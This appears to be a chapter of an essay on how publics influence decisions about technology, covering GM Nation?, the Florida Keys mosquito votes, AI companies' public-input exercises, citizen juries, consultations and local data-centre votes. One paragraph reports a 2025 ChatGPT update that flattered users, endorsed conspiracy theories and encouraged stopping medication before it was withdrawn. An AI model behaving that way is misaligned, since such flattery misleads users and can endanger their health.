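According to the journalist McCarthy, 86% of the people who sent in forms were unhappy about eating GM food. Just over half never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The recruited groups also didn't want farmers to start growing them soon, but preferred a delay to a permanent ban and were less sure of their views.

The results differed again in a representative survey of 1,363 people, in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither (Ipsos, *GM Food*). *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the survey with the forms and concluded that the forms did not fully represent public opinion, which was much more ambivalent.

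The biotechnology industry claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, which the chairman of the debate rejected. Self-selection could produce such a result without orchestration. If 36% of the public are opponents, and each is about 11 times as likely as anyone else to send in a form, then opponents will send 86% of the forms. This is only a rough comparison, because the survey and the forms asked different questions. Fewer than one Briton in a thousand sent a form, so opponents wouldn't have needed to be unusually enthusiastic to create that difference. John Whittingdale, the opposition spokesman, still told Parliament that the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against growing GM crops.

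As people in the recruited groups learned more, they became more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks. But the country as a whole did not become more hostile. In polls that used the same question, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% in the survey after the debate, mainly because more people said they neither supported nor opposed it. The debate may not have contributed to this fall, but it can't have started a panic.

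In the same survey, 31% agreed that the idea of GM food filled them with dread, while 81% agreed that the general public should be involved in decisions about it. At least half therefore wanted the public involved without agreeing that they felt dread. Pidgeon (2004) also reports in *Perceptions and Public Policy* that 77% thought debates like GM Nation? would be useful for other new technologies, though hardly any of them can have taken part in this one.

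The participants had no power over the decision, and many suspected that the government had already made it. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the debate was not meant to be a referendum. In her statement (Beckett, 2004), she opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape because large field trials had shown that the way farmers would manage these crops could harm wildlife. She agreed in principle to one GM maize, on condition that farmers grew it as they had in the trials and that its owner did further monitoring.

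Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the variety, gave up on growing it in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's complaint that the conditions meant another open-ended delay, which would make the five-year-old variety "economically unviable". Bayer's decision left Britain with no GM crop ready to grow.

This is a less clear case of fear blocking a technology than it looks. Years of public hostility had certainly made British ministers and supermarkets cautious, but GM Nation? probably changed very little. The government's own study had found that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only small benefits, and two of the three crops failed because of evidence from fields rather than the opinions people gave on forms. If Britain lost something valuable, it was the unmeasurable benefit of better crops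 that companies might have developed later for a market with less opposition.

### One county, two answers

The Florida Keys, a chain of islands off the southern tip of Florida, had an outbreak of dengue fever in 2009. The British company Oxitec offered to release male mosquitoes, which don't bite, genetically modified so that their offspring would die young. This would shrink the population of the species that spreads dengue and Zika. By 2016, Zika had reached Miami and federal regulators had cleared a trial in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people. Opponents pressured the elected board that controls mosquitoes in the Keys into calling a vote, WUSF (2016) reported.

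In November Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224, while Monroe County, which covers all of the Keys, voted for it by 23,218 to 16,912, according to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. Neither vote was binding. Most of the five board members had promised to follow the public, Scientific American noted, but they had not said whether that meant Key Haven or the whole county.

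This case is a good example of the boundary problem. Everyone in the Keys would benefit if the mosquitoes worked, but the people of Key Haven would bear most of the risk if something went wrong. Under the proportional voting that Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, each Key Haven vote would have had to count more than 32 times as much as a vote elsewhere to reverse the county's decision. That much extra weight might be fair for a toxic waste dump, but it seems like a lot for mosquitoes that don't bite and whose offspring die, unless the residents had evidence of a danger that regulators had missed.

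The board respected both results. It approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two (Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*), and KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016) reports that its chairman expected the trial to take place elsewhere in the county. Board members also had reason to listen to voters, since three of the five seats were up for election on the same day and one commissioner lost his after 20 years, according to WLRN (2016).

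The first release did not happen until 2021. Opponents caused some of that delay, but Oxitec had also switched to a new strain of mosquito, and a different federal agency had taken over the approval. In August 2020 the local board voted 4–1 to proceed, according to the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District. In 2022 the company put its boxes of mosquito eggs on the property of resident volunteers, all of them on another island, Vaca Key (project announcement, *FKMCD* 2022). The volunteers could consent only for their own property, but the mosquitoes could fly onto their neighbors' land.

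The vote didn't end the argument either. During the trial, the Miami Herald found people throughout the Keys who still objected, including one who asked why the company was still evaluating the trial if it was a success. The project released no modified mosquitoes in 2024, and Oxitec (2024) said monitoring had shown the earlier ones disappearing on schedule. That addresses one of the opponents' fears, though the company helped run the monitoring. The monitoring doesn't establish that the mosquitoes reduced disease, so we can't say how much the Keys lost by waiting.

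### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies kept the decisions for themselves in the best-known exercises they have run, so participants could not have blocked anything. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans through a survey company, which matched them to the population by age, sex, income and region. The participants suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. They split over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the researchers left divisive statements like these out of the chatbot's constitution. About half of that constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

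Anthropic then trained one small model on each document. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. This is some evidence that public input can improve a product, but it comes from one test that Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic used little of the public's version after that. In 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited the exercise. In January 2026 it replaced the old list of principles with a long document written by its own staff.

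In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants for teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. The teams tried video discussions, online voting and AI systems that summarised what people had in common. They found that participants' opinions could change from day to day and that people without good internet access were hard to reach. OpenAI formed a small team to continue the work. In August 2025, it published a survey in which about 1,000 people in several countries judged how its models should answer difficult requests. They mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules. Where they disagreed, the company changed some rules and refused to change others, including one about political messages tailored to particular audiences.

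Some people have influenced AI companies more by complaining. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon reported online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). The users were as self-selected as the people who filled in GM Nation? forms, but it mattered much less that they weren't typical, because they reported what the model had done and gave examples that anyone could check.

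Dai and colleagues point out that this works only for faults that attract attention on social media. A model that gives bad advice to a few hundred people with a rare illness won't go viral. They want a permanent system that collects reports and looks for patterns, as American health agencies do for vaccine side effects. Someone would have to read the reports, though the people who filed them would still have no vote.

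### Juries on AI

In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator helped test whether ordinary citizens would reject AI systems that nobody can explain, as we would expect if frightened people reject whatever they don't understand. Two juries of 18 people, chosen to resemble the population, met for five days each, one in Coventry and the other in Manchester. They heard from experts, then considered a choice between a very accurate AI system whose decisions couldn't be explained and a less accurate one whose decisions could.

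The jurors mostly preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they gave explanations at least as much weight for hiring and criminal justice. A patient having a stroke mainly wants the right treatment, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to do differently or whether to sue. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their reasons are good whether or not most people share them. The regulator's guidance the following year told organisations to consider the setting when deciding what to explain.

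In Taiwan, public worry quickly became law. In 2024 the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking for views on online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. From the volunteers, it chose a representative group of about 450. They discussed remedies in small online groups and strongly supported making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. That July the legislature passed a law that required this and made platforms share liability for some losses. Tang has since said that impersonation advertisements fell by more than 90%, but Tang organised the exercise and is not the best judge of its success.

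These people were worried, and they used their influence to stop a fraud rather than a technology. This was easy because almost nobody defends fake advertisements. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have sped up the law and shown legislators that the public supported it, without changing its content.

Companies have paid for larger exercises. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same questions before and after a weekend of discussion, and were generally somewhat more positive about AI afterward. People in five countries, including India and Nigeria, discussed AI agents in a later forum, whose results came out in 2025. They were willing to let agents remember past conversations if users knew about it and could control it. In November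 2025 the lab held another forum on agents, in India and the United States, with several companies as partners. Participants trusted agents more with low-risk chores than with medical or financial decisions.

Even if deliberation makes people think about probabilities, as Sunstein hopes, it could leave them more or less worried. The British groups became more worried about the risks of GM food, while Meta's participants became more positive about AI. The organisers differed as well as the technologies, and whoever writes the briefing papers can influence the result without lying. Meta's forums were also about how its products should work, so participants who wanted companies to stop building more capable models had no question under which to say so.

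### Comments nobody answered

Most people who want to tell a government what they think about AI have to send a written comment. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three consultations from 2023 and 2024 that collected such comments. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI. The United States received 326, or about one for every million Americans, on whether to restrict AI models that anyone can download. Colombia received 73 on its national plan for AI.

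Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its draft plan and didn't attach the plan to the announcement. One respondent complained that it was difficult to find. Over half of the respondents were academics. The government published the final plan six days after comments closed and said that citizens had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found that it had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked. American officials asked 9 main questions and 52 smaller ones, and most respondents didn't finish them. An official later said that the agency had "listened to concerns", but didn't say what they were.

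Australia did much more. It gave people two months to comment, held a dozen meetings, including an online one with 345 participants, and published a report on what it heard. It also appointed a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards, which many submissions had asked for. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, since they describe officials linking particular comments to particular measures.

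They make a stronger case that the other two governments left no way to tell whether comments had any effect. The comments may still have had one. Many of the anonymous American commenters wanted AI models to remain freely available, and the agency decided against restricting them for the time being. It may have listened to the commenters or already agreed with them. People could tell which if the agency had published its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main arguments, as Daly proposes for AI contracts.

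The American comments are also evidence that consultations on AI don't attract only frightened people, since this one attracted enthusiasts, who had a free product to lose. Someone with vague worries about where AI is heading may not know that the agency exists, let alone be able to answer its 61 questions.

### Saying no to a data centre

Residents have far more power over the buildings in which AI runs. A data centre usually needs land-use permission, which an elected council or, in some places, the voters can refuse. The industry lost nearly everywhere in the local votes of November 2026. If the resulting bans stand, they will be the clearest case so far of a worried public stopping AI projects.

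Local protests may stop fewer data centres than they seem to. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against annexing the site of a proposed data centre known as Project Blue, after residents packed public meetings to object to its use of water in a desert. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer instead switched to air cooling, which saved a great deal of water, and went ahead with its plans outside the city limits, under the county's rules. State regulators approved its electricity contract that December.

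The board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan, voted 4–1 in September 2025 against rezoning land for a huge data centre. The developer and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Although the board had the legal power to refuse, the township didn't have the money to defend its decision against a company with billions at stake, and it settled in October. The developer got its site, which OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The township got limits on the project and about $14 million for local fire services, farmland and other causes.

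In both places, as in Key Haven and Somerville, local opposition changed where or how a project went ahead. Barbara Ackermann, a Cambridge councillor, likewise said in 1977 that scientists kept out of their laboratories would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. A town can protect its own water by opposing a project, but it can't do much about AI unless so many towns refuse that companies run out of places to build, and even then they might build abroad.

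The voters' reasons therefore matter, but a ballot doesn't show whether someone voted no because of noise or superintelligence. In Tucson, many opponents remained opposed after the developer dropped its plan to use city water. They may have disliked AI all along, but air cooling also uses more electricity, which gave them another local reason to object. The Annenberg surveys provide a better clue, because views of AI in general hardly changed while opposition to local data centres was rising. A growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain much of the increase, though existing dislike could still explain some of the initial opposition.

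Pollsters could measure how much of the opposition is to AI by describing the same building to two random groups, to one as a data centre for AI and to the other as a data centre for hospital records. If 60% of people opposed the first and 45% the second, AI itself would account for 15 points. The other 45% would be objecting to the building's size, water use and noise, and a developer could win some of them over by paying for its own power lines or moving the cooling fans. Those changes wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the AI models inside may kill everyone, but that person has a better argument for a national law than for a ban in one town.

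### Good samples and real power

The juries and deliberative forums are better evidence of what an informed public thinks than the GM Nation? forms, but only somewhat better. A random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. GM Nation?'s recruited groups were less informative than such a sample because their members discussed the subject together and so did not judge independently. People invited at random can also refuse, and those who give up a weekend to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't.

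The data-centre votes have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Thousands of people voted, and they had reason to take the votes seriously because many of the results were legally binding. But a measure usually reaches the ballot because opponents have already organised, while councils approve other data centres without much argument. The industry's record of one win in nearly 40 votes therefore can't be generalised to all towns. The totals that campaigners and companies quote also need careful reading. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025. The money lost is smaller than that, because a project that opens a year late in the next county loses far less than its full value.

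None of these exercises let a representative and well-informed group of citizens make the final decision about a technology. Cambridge came closest, because the council had the power to ban the research and adopted its lay board's proposal instead. But Sullivan picked the board's members, and a different manager might have picked people who agreed with Vellucci.

In several Oregon elections since 2010, about twenty voters chosen by lot have studied a ballot measure for a few days, questioned both sides and written a one-page statement of the strongest arguments and most reliable facts. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every household, and all voters then decide the measure in a binding vote. A town could do the same before it votes on a data centre, and its panel could ask the developer how much water the site will use and how it will affect residents' bills.
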